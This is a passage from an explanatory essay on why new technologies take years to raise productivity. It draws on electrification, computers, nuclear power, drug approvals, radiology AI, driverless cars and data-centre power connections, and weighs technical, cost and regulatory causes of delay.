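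Other events helped make the 1920s exceptional. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave manufacturers a strong reason to reorganise. The war may also have postponed investment until the 1920s.

Electrification therefore doesn't explain the whole boom. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts uses an estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points, or less than half, of the 5.3 percent annual growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Richard Langlois, an economist quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks America's "institutional tolerance for creative destruction" might be a better explanation. If he is right, institutions mattered more than David and Wright suggest.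 But that tolerance could explain a sudden jump after 1919 only if it increased at about the same time.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

Solow's 1987 remark about computers and the productivity statistics, which became known as the Solow paradox, came about 16 years after the first microprocessor. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*).

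Economists offered three main explanations. Some argued that the statistics missed real improvements, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. Others said that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought the benefits were real but would take decades to arrive, as they had with electric motors. In 1979 computers provided only about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. By 1990 the figure was 13.8 percent, which David considered roughly comparable to how far factories had electrified at the start of the twentieth century.

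He also compared the personal computers of the 1980s to a motor turning an old line shaft. These general-purpose machines displaced ones built for a single task, such as dedicated word processors. People used them to make better-looking documents and new kinds of reports, but the organisation of work hardly changed. Many were used as simple terminals for the company's mainframe. Even writing a letter now involved style sheets, file servers and backup copies, and these extra chores could use up the time the computer had saved.

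Critics objected that the comparison with electricity was useless because computers had become cheaper so much faster. David replied that computing services, including software, had fallen in price by an estimated 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. Electric power had fallen by 7 percent a year over the first half of the twentieth century. In any case, he argued, the pace of change depended on how easily firms could alter everything around the machine.

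The surge came in the late 1990s. Crafts reports that information and communications technology added about 0.7 percentage points to annual US growth until the mid-1990s and more than twice that in the following years. Even the earlier figure was higher than steam's contribution to British growth at any time. He concludes that the true paradox is why economists had expected so much so soon. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of computers, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements but have no such adjustment for steam engines. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that computers were unusually slow to raise growth.

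### Investment that the statistics miss

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained these delays more precisely in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, it spends heavily on redesigning its work, training people and organising its data. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms invest and too high later, when they collect the returns. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

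Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $100,000 worth of goods a week. The firm moves ten of them off production for a year to rebuild its procedures around new software, and weekly output drops to $90,000. A statistician who can't measure the value of the new procedures records a 10 percent fall in productivity. The next year the ten workers return to production and weekly output rises to $110,000, so the statistician records a 22 percent rise in productivity. Part of that rise is the return on the previous year's uncounted work of rebuilding the procedures.

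Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16 percent above the official level. If AI is following the same J-curve, today's official productivity figures partly reflect companies that are preparing to use it. But the figures would look much the same if those companies were wasting their money, so a J-curve is easy to recognise only after measured productivity rises.

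Company profits show a faint sign of such a dip. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, compared large US companies between 2016 and 2025. Among technology firms, profit margins averaged 14.4 percent for those that reported no AI use, 12.4 percent for those that used AI in particular products or processes, and 17.4 percent for those that had integrated it deeply. These are averages for different firms at different stages, so they don't show that any one company went through a dip and recovered. More profitable firms may simply adopt more AI. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity.

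### New technologies now reach countries sooner

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries and estimated how long after each invention a country began to use it. The average lag was 45 years, with large differences between countries and between technologies. Lags have shortened for newer technologies, from an average of around a century for steamships to roughly fifteen years for personal computers.

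This is good evidence against assuming that AI must take as long as steam did. But an adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, and a country can have a technology for decades while few people use it. Taftville's mill, for example, had electricity in the 1890s, long before most American factories did. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but had fallen further behind in how much they used them.

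### When people resisted the machines

Many workers openly opposed new machines, though this played little part in the delays described so far. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery that they blamed for lower wages and lost work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops to the affected districts, and mill owners went on mechanising. Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought these riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

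Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading abroad. From 1718 the law restricted skilled workers' freedom to take their trades overseas, and later acts banned the export of textile machinery. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for America anyway. He soon had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built from designs he had memorised. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely in 1824 and lifted the machinery ban in 1843.

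The ban failed because one man could memorize the designs and take them abroad. Someone whose local council refuses to let them build can't get around the refusal this way, although they can build somewhere else.

Established businesses can resist more quietly than rioters, by lobbying for rules that protect them. Such lobbying is difficult to measure, so Comin and Hobijn tested its effect indirectly in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009). They reasoned that if lobbying slows new technology, a country's political system should matter most when the technology threatens an existing one, because that is when somebody has a business to defend. Across 20 technologies in 23 countries, they found that institutions affecting how easily lobbies can obtain protective rules had a significantly larger effect on a technology's spread when it had an older competitor.

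They did not observe the lobbying itself, so something else about these technologies could explain part of the result. Still, it is the best statistical evidence here that politics can slow a technology that works.

### How much of the delay was institutional?

| Technology | Starting point | Widespread use | Main effect on productivity | Main causes of delay | Role of law and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
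| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power, 1830 | 1850 to 1875 | Inefficient engines; cheap water power | Small |
| Electricity in US factories | First factory use, about 1883 | Half of factory power, by 1919 | 1920s | Early motors; serviceable old plants; redesign of machines and factories | Moderate, mainly through regulation of utilities |
| Computers in the US | Microprocessor, about 1971 | 1980s and 1990s | Late 1990s | Firms that bought computers but did not reorganise | Small |

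Technical immaturity and cost account for most of the delay with steam. Institutions explain a good part of the delays with electricity and computers if the term is broad enough to include companies' failure to reorganise internally, but much less if it covers only laws, approvals and politics.

Even the broad definition needs care. If a mill owner in 1901 could have consulted the cleverest engineer who ever lived, the engineer could have designed a better motor and an ideal factory layout, so any time lost on those problems was a technical delay. The engineer could also have explained unit drive to the foremen, but he couldn't have made it profitable to demolish a mill with twenty years of use left. That part of the delay came from cost, and it would have existed even in a country with no regulators and very flexible managers.

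These histories may still understate how much laws and politics will matter for AI. A manufacturer in 1901 could rearrange a factory, and an office manager in 1985 could buy a computer, largely without asking anyone's permission. Opening a hospital or a nuclear power plant today requires approvals, which have held up nuclear power even though the technology already works. Steam, electricity and computers spread first where owners were free to use them. AI can do the same in software or advertising, but businesses have much less freedom in the big, slow industries on Dourado's list, such as housing and energy.

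### Does AI fit the pattern?

The need to rebuild, the biggest obstacle to electrification, hardly applies to companies that want to use AI, because most of them buy it as an online service and use it on computers they already own. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between how far companies had adopted AI and how much they spent on buildings and equipment. A few technology giants pay for the data centres, much as the utilities paid for power stations, and everyone else can connect at once. Old software can be as awkward as old shafting, but a firm can usually replace it in stages.

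AI may also help with its own installation, which electric motors could not do. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free, because productivity did not rise automatically when a factory switched to unit drive. Its engineers had to work out what suited each customer. An AI system can already do some of the equivalent work, such as reading a company's old code and connecting its databases, for thousands of companies at once.

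These are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. The evidence on use is mixed, mainly because signing up for AI is much easier than rebuilding a business around it. The Census Bureau's survey found that 19.8 percent of all US firms were using AI in late April 2026, and the share has risen since. To measure how deeply companies use AI, Yu and colleagues had an AI model read the annual reports of large US firms in the S&P 500 and rate each firm's use from 1 to 5. In 2025, only 21 percent were at least using AI in production with financial results in mind, up from 5 percent in 2022. Just 11 percent had integrated it deeply, and about two thirds of those were technology companies.

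Banks are a good example of the gap. About 85 percent of the banks in the index had put AI into particular products or processes in 2025, but only 8 percent had reached the production stage and none had integrated it deeply. Annual reports are an imperfect guide because companies choose what to mention, but the ratings broadly agree with other data. Across industries, their correlation is 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with a measure based on business spending on AI.

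AI use looks even shallower as a share of working time. More than half of adults had already tried generative AI by August 2025, but American workers spent an estimated 5.7 percent of their hours using it that month, according to Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run a national survey of its use. That share had grown quickly, from 4.1 percent nine months earlier, and is probably higher now.

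A low share matters because of a result that David derived for any technology that cuts costs. Suppose a fraction s of production uses the new method, which lowers costs by a fraction d. Average cost is then 1 − ds, where the old cost is 1, and productivity grows at the rate

d × (yearly increase in s) / (1 − ds)

If use follows the usual S-shaped curve, the share of production using the technology rises fastest at 50 percent. Productivity growth peaks a little later, because average cost keeps falling and each further saving is a larger percentage of it. For a technology that halves costs, the peak comes when 59 percent of production uses it. At 5 percent, the boost to growth is about a seventh as large.

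Electric motors took twenty years to go from less than 5 percent of factory power to more than half. If AI use went from 5.7 percent of working hours to half in five years, its strongest effect on growth would not come until after 2030. David warned against using such comparisons as a timetable, since the path depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Working hours may also be the wrong measure for AI, because an AI agent can work through the night without adding to the hours people spend using it. A motor did nothing unless somebody was running the machine.

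## Where have approvals and licences held back technology that works?

People who expect institutions to limit AI often cite nuclear reactors, new drugs, software that reads medical scans and driverless cars, because these all need permissions that a new phone app does not. Rules slowed all of them, but so did poor management, weak demand, slow biology and unfinished technology. Unfinished technology explains most of the wait for driverless cars before about 2020.

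### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, the political scientist Roger Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Inflation-adjusted costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

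The rules changed a lot in between. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to do its own review of each plant's environmental effects. Regulators wrote new fire rules after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the Three Mile Island accident led to many more requirements. Utilities had to apply many of these rules to plants that were already half built, which meant redesigning systems and tearing out finished work. They also needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and won its full operating licence in 1989. But the county had refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and that same year the owner agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

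Shoreham's failure was almost purely institutional, but most plants also had other problems. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973, and then its growth slowed sharply. Some utilities slowed construction because they no longer needed the power, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

High interest rates made any delay very expensive, but the figures above don't show this because they are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that such costs are incomplete and misleading. Their objection matters most for slow projects. With steady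 spending and interest at 8 percent, borrowing adds about a fifth to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, but nearly doubles the cost of one that takes fifteen.

Other countries did better at building reactors. Pielke reports that France typically finished its standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, and that their costs rose only modestly. South Korea has built reactors steadily since the 1980s, and Pielke puts its costs at $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with close to $10,000 for the recent Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia. Nobody has independently verified most of the Asian cost figures, so the true gap may be smaller.

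France had nuclear safety regulators too, so strict rules alone can't explain the American record. But France had a single state-owned utility that ordered the same design again and again. The United States had dozens of utilities with their own designs and contractors, and engineers had to work out each new rule plant by plant. Changing rules did more damage in the United States because the industry was so fragmented.

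The Vogtle nuclear plant is the best evidence that regulators aren't to blame for every delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to license Vogtle's two new reactors, from 2008 to 2012. The first was finished in 2023 and the second in 2024, both about seven years late. Construction had begun before engineers finished the detailed design, factory-made sections arrived late or defective, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. France has had similar trouble since it stopped building regularly. It began no reactors at home between 1991 and 2007, and the one it started in 2007, at Flamanville, reached the grid twelve years late. The US Department of Energy thinks it might take 10 to 20 reactors of one design to bring costs down to their lowest level.

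Some American states still don't allow new reactors. Fourteen adopted restrictions, and almost half of those have removed them over the past decade, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In April 2026, New Jersey ended a ban dating from the 1970s, the second state to do so this year after Illinois (American Nuclear Society, *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, 2026). Restrictions remained in California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont (World Nuclear News, *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*).

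Many of these laws set conditions that a builder cannot meet. Minnesota won't allow new reactors until there is a permanent federal site for high-level waste, and Oregon requires both such a site and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. The federal government has never opened such a site. But lifting a ban doesn't guarantee a new reactor. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, and neither has gained a reactor since, which suggests that cost was holding back construction there.

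The countries that built reactors cheaply also provide strong evidence for strict oversight. South Korea shut down reactors in 2013 after investigators found that suppliers had forged safety tests for control cables. Japan also avoided costs like America's, but after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns a parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the regulators and the plant's owner. Neither episode justifies every American rule. Delaying nuclear plants also causes deaths when coal plants run in their place, because air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

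### New drugs

A new drug normally has to pass three phases of human trials before a company can ask the FDA to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's summary of the phases.

| Phase | Main question | People | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
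| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the pass rates in the last column shows that about 6 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. In industry data for 2011 to 2020, the phase 3 pass rate was much higher, at 58 percent, but the overall chance of approval was similar, at 8 percent.

AI has mostly sped up the work that comes before the stages in this table. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target in the body to having a drug candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests, a process that usually takes several years. Designing drugs faster doesn't shorten the trials. Designing better drugs could help more, because phase 2 is where most drugs turn out not to work. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate, twice as many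 drugs would reach patients from the same number of phase 1 trials, even if each trial took just as long.

There is little sign so far that approvals have held back AI-derived drugs that work. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 such drugs that BCG consultants had tracked through phase 1 had succeeded, a higher rate than usual. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the historical rate. Ten drugs are too few to settle the question, and companies designed them with much older AI than today's.

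No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by late 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, which the FDA is due to decide on in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It appears to work very well. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for an existing pill of the same type.

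It is doubtful that this drug counts as AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining physics simulations with machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes the company's head of research rejecting the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib, Insilico's pill for a fatal scarring of the lungs, fits the description better because generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial.

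#### How much of the wait is biology?

Zasocitinib's history helps to separate the time a drug spends on biology from the time it spends on procedure. Nimbus dates the compound to 2020, so a decision in March 2027 will come about seven years later. The company began its phase 2b trial in August 2021 and had results in November 2022, according to the investor site LifeSciVC. Patients took the drug for only 12 weeks of those fifteen months. Phase 3 was due to start in 2023, and its main results, measured after 16 weeks of treatment, came out in December 2025. Takeda then planned to begin applying for approval in its 2026 financial year, and the FDA's decision will come fifteen months after the results.

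AJMC (2025) reported that side effects up to week 24 looked mild, but regulators also check for problems that take longer to appear. Under international guidelines, at least 100 patients should take a long-term medicine for a year before approval. Even with that year included, waiting for the drug's effects to show in patients accounts for less than two of zasocitinib's seven years of development. The rest went on laboratory tests, setting up trials, finding patients, analysing data, selling the drug to Takeda, writing the application and waiting for a decision.

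Recruitment accounts for much of the time in other trials too. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial gives about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres a year of treatment, but its registry entry lists the main results as expected in October 2029, three years after the first dose. Generate Biomedicines treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, its AI-optimised asthma antibody, in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028. Some of that time is unavoidable, because a trial needs people who have the right disease and are willing to take part. But coordination, which the FDA only partly controls, is also slow because hospitals negotiate contracts one at a time and ethics boards review the same plan separately.

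The FDA has been trying to speed up its own part. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise certain companies a review in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said they would by default accept one major trial, plus supporting evidence, rather than the traditional two. But the government cut about 3,500 of the agency's staff in 2025, which can only make quick reviews harder. Even a one-month review would save zasocitinib just five months out of seven years. Dropping the second trial saves a lot of money but often little time, because companies usually run the two at once.

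Trials catch harms that nobody can yet predict from a molecule. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as its designers intended, but the company stopped a phase 3 trial of 15,000 people in 2006 after 82 patients on the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women without good evidence that it was safe, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to approve the drug.

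People with the disease that rentosertib targets typically live three to five years after diagnosis. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if all goes well, so even if the drug works, many of today's patients won't live to take it.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have passed, and the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent, while their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Of 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis.

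US payment and approval rules protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The FDA has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the agency holds software that works without a physician to a much higher standard. Such software has to detect scans it can't handle and leave them unread. Malpractice insurers are also wary because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and many contracts now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed.

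A product with a narrow use can overcome these barriers. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is allowed to operate without a doctor reading the image. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and the photographs must be of sufficient quality. Its maker compensates clinics for its errors if the clinics follow the instructions.

For most of the decade, though, the models weren't good enough to replace anyone. Mousa reports that their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital. In 2024, 38 percent of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites had been tested on data from a single hospital. Most models detect one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day's work.

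Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it, and the rest on things like supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same staff could handle at most 56 percent more patients. That is a big gain, but caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025 without it. The possible gain is larger for the many radiologists who now work from home and do little but read scans.

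Training also limits how quickly hospitals can hire more radiologists. Training posts grew by 33 percent between 2010 and 2022, but the number of practising radiologists grew by only 12 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. This shortage raises pay and gives hospitals a strong reason to want AI.

Mammography shows what can go wrong when approval and payment come before good evidence. In 1998 the FDA approved software to help find breast cancer, and in 2001 Medicare began paying extra for it. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using such software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In an experiment, specialists who used the software caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without it caught 68 percent. Many of those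 using it seem to have relaxed when it flagged nothing. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

Newer software is much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those a radiologist missed, were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it (HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026)).

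American clinics can't get that saving the same way, because they generally have only one radiologist read each mammogram. Sweden normally uses two, and the trial saved work mainly by using one for low-risk scans. To save as much, American clinics would have to let AI clear some scans alone, and Medicare wouldn't pay for those. The payment rule may now be what limits AI's use for this task.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the regulatory problem were solved (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*). Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called this unrealistic and unhelpful (AuntMinnie, *ARRS*). Katz's case is stronger for routine mammograms than for radiology as a whole,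 because nobody has run a trial like MASAI for most kinds of scan.

### Driverless cars

Google began its driverless-car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. By early 2026 Waymo was carrying the public with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and was opening in more cities in Texas and Florida.

The law doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to driverless cars, because they appeared years after some states allowed them. Texas legalised cars with no human on board in 2017 and Florida did so in 2019, but Waymo opened to the public in Austin only in March 2025 and in Miami in January 2026. Its first public service without drivers began in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, five years after Arizona's governor had invited companies to test there. The technology wasn't ready, and even when it worked in one place, the company still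 had to map each new city, test in it and pay for a fleet.

California required more permits, but they took only months. At the end of 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. It got permission in August 2023, over the objections of city officials who complained that stalled cars were blocking fire engines. Federal rules were a bigger obstacle for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. General Motors asked for an exemption for one such vehicle in February 2022, and regulators still hadn't decided when the company gave up on the vehicle in July 2024.

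Some places still don't allow driverless cars. As of early 2026, New York State required a licensed person behind the wheel, so Waymo could only test in New York City with a specialist in the driver's seat. In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had opposed it. Boston and Washington, D.C., where Waymo also wanted to operate, had not yet allowed cars without a human operator either.

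The safety record makes these refusals harder to defend than they were five years ago. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The company calculates that they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo has an interest in reporting a low crash rate, but the insurer Swiss Re also found about 90 percent fewer injury claims when it worked with Waymo to study an earlier 25 million miles.

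Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was below average. The cars also make mistakes that few human drivers would repeat so often. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin.

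The worst accidents happened at companies whose cars were less ready. In December 2016 Uber refused to get a testing permit in California, so the state revoked its cars' registrations. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing causes. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, since it mostly required insurance, trained drivers and reporting.

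California's permits did matter in 2023. After another driver hit a woman in San Francisco, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Waymo kept its permits and continued expanding in the city, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

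## Why does it take years to connect a data centre to power?

Most AI models can be sold without the kind of approval that new drugs and driverless cars need, but the data centres that run them need land, permits and a lot of electricity. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts (GW). That is as much as 313,000 typical American family homes use at peak times, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

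In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction by satellite and sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies.

### From empty land to a working data centre

A developer starts by securing land, and the city or county decides whether a data centre may go there. The developer also asks the local utility for power. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and helps assess these requests. The largest is PJM, which covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago.

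Engineers then model the grid at its busiest, with the data centre added, and look for lines or transformers that would overload. The developer sees the estimated cost of upgrades and decides whether to continue. If the developer goes ahead, the utility designs the physical connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. This process of studies, upgrades and approvals is called interconnection.

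The developer also needs an air permit, even with a grid connection, because most data centres have diesel generators for emergencies.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Landowner; city or county | Months, or over a year if the land needs rezoning |
| Grid study | Utility and grid operator | Months to several years |
| Grid upgrades | Utility, with state regulators approving the costs | Often two years or more |
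| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | About a month for some low emitters; a year or more for large ones |
| Electrical equipment | Manufacturers | Over a year for most items; three to four years for some large transformers |
| Construction and switching on | Developer, then utility | Ten or eleven months for a fast 50-megawatt building; longer for a big campus |

Many of these steps overlap, so the whole process takes less time than the steps added together. The grid connection usually takes longest, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

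Utilities also miss the dates they promise for supplying power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a utility that promises 500 megawatts by 2027 and later delays it to 2029, because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. In many cases the utility pays no penalty.

### Why first-come queues clog

Power plants wait in a separate queue from data centres, but a grid operator can't promise reliable power to new customers without enough plants. The median plant's wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) gives a median of 55 months for plants built in 2024, up from 36 in 2015. The median passed five years in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts it at 4.8 years for plants that opened in the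 first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

Grid operators traditionally studied requests in order of arrival and charged very little to join the queue. This gave developers good reason to apply before they had a customer, or to apply at several sites for one project to see which was cheapest to connect.

Suppose the developers of plants A, B and C all apply to use the same line. Engineers find that the line has room for A, but B would need a new $50 million transformer. They then study C on the assumption that B's transformer will be there. If B drops out, they have to redo C's study, and C's developer may have to pay the $50 million. If C leaves too, the studies for the plants behind it also become useless. In one extreme case, a 242-megawatt wind farm was already running when a new study raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

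By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating, according to the American Public Power Association. Long waits and unpredictable costs encourage developers to file additional speculative requests.

Data centre developers also request power for projects they may never build. By mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68 percent of them came from developers who didn't control the land, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). In 2025 the utility began making new data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, even if they didn't use it, and requests fell by more than half. In April 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record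 demand.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, tried to fix the queue for power plants with an order in 2023. Grid operators now have to study plants in groups and split the upgrade costs among the plants in each group, so one withdrawal disrupts the others less. Developers have to pay larger deposits and show that they control a site. The national queue has since shrunk from nearly 2,600 GW to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, and California's has halved in three years, according to S&P Global (2026).

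The median wait will take longer to reflect these reforms, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after a typical wait joined the queue in about 2021, before the order existed.

### Power lines, pipelines and federal review

New transmission lines could bring power from places that have plenty, but a long line generally needs approval from each state it crosses and often from federal land agencies. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the federal government in 2008 but didn't start construction until 2023. The military caused part of the delay by objecting to a route near a missile range. The wind farm that SunZia serves, which would be the largest onshore one in the country, was due to open in 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026).

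Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund. The most thorough of these reviews took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Most data centres avoid such a review because they are built on private land with private money, but the power lines and pipelines that serve them may need one.

In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for the longest environmental reviews, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover. The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. It would narrow reviews and give opponents less time to sue, but it still needed the Senate's approval. None of these changes removes a state's power to refuse a transmission line.

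Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had trouble with several kinds of approval at once. Its developers planned two gas plants on the site (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant faces a much longer review, so the developers asked for limits just below that. One plant's equipment could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but they proposed to run it so that it emitted no more than 248.9.

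State officials replied that they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. They also received about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developers switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons a year. But they still needed a gas pipeline, and the State Land Office had refused to let it cross state land. In May FERC opened a full review because the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. The pipeline was contractually due to open in August, but it still had no approved route when that date passed. The state's supreme court paused the air permit proceedings the same month.

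In June, SemiAnalysis expected the campus to get its first power in 2029, but by September it expected gas to arrive in spring 2027. These delays are hard to predict, even for a specialist firm. In Texas, by contrast, a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant got its air permit in 26 days for a $900 fee.

### Who writes the rules for large users?

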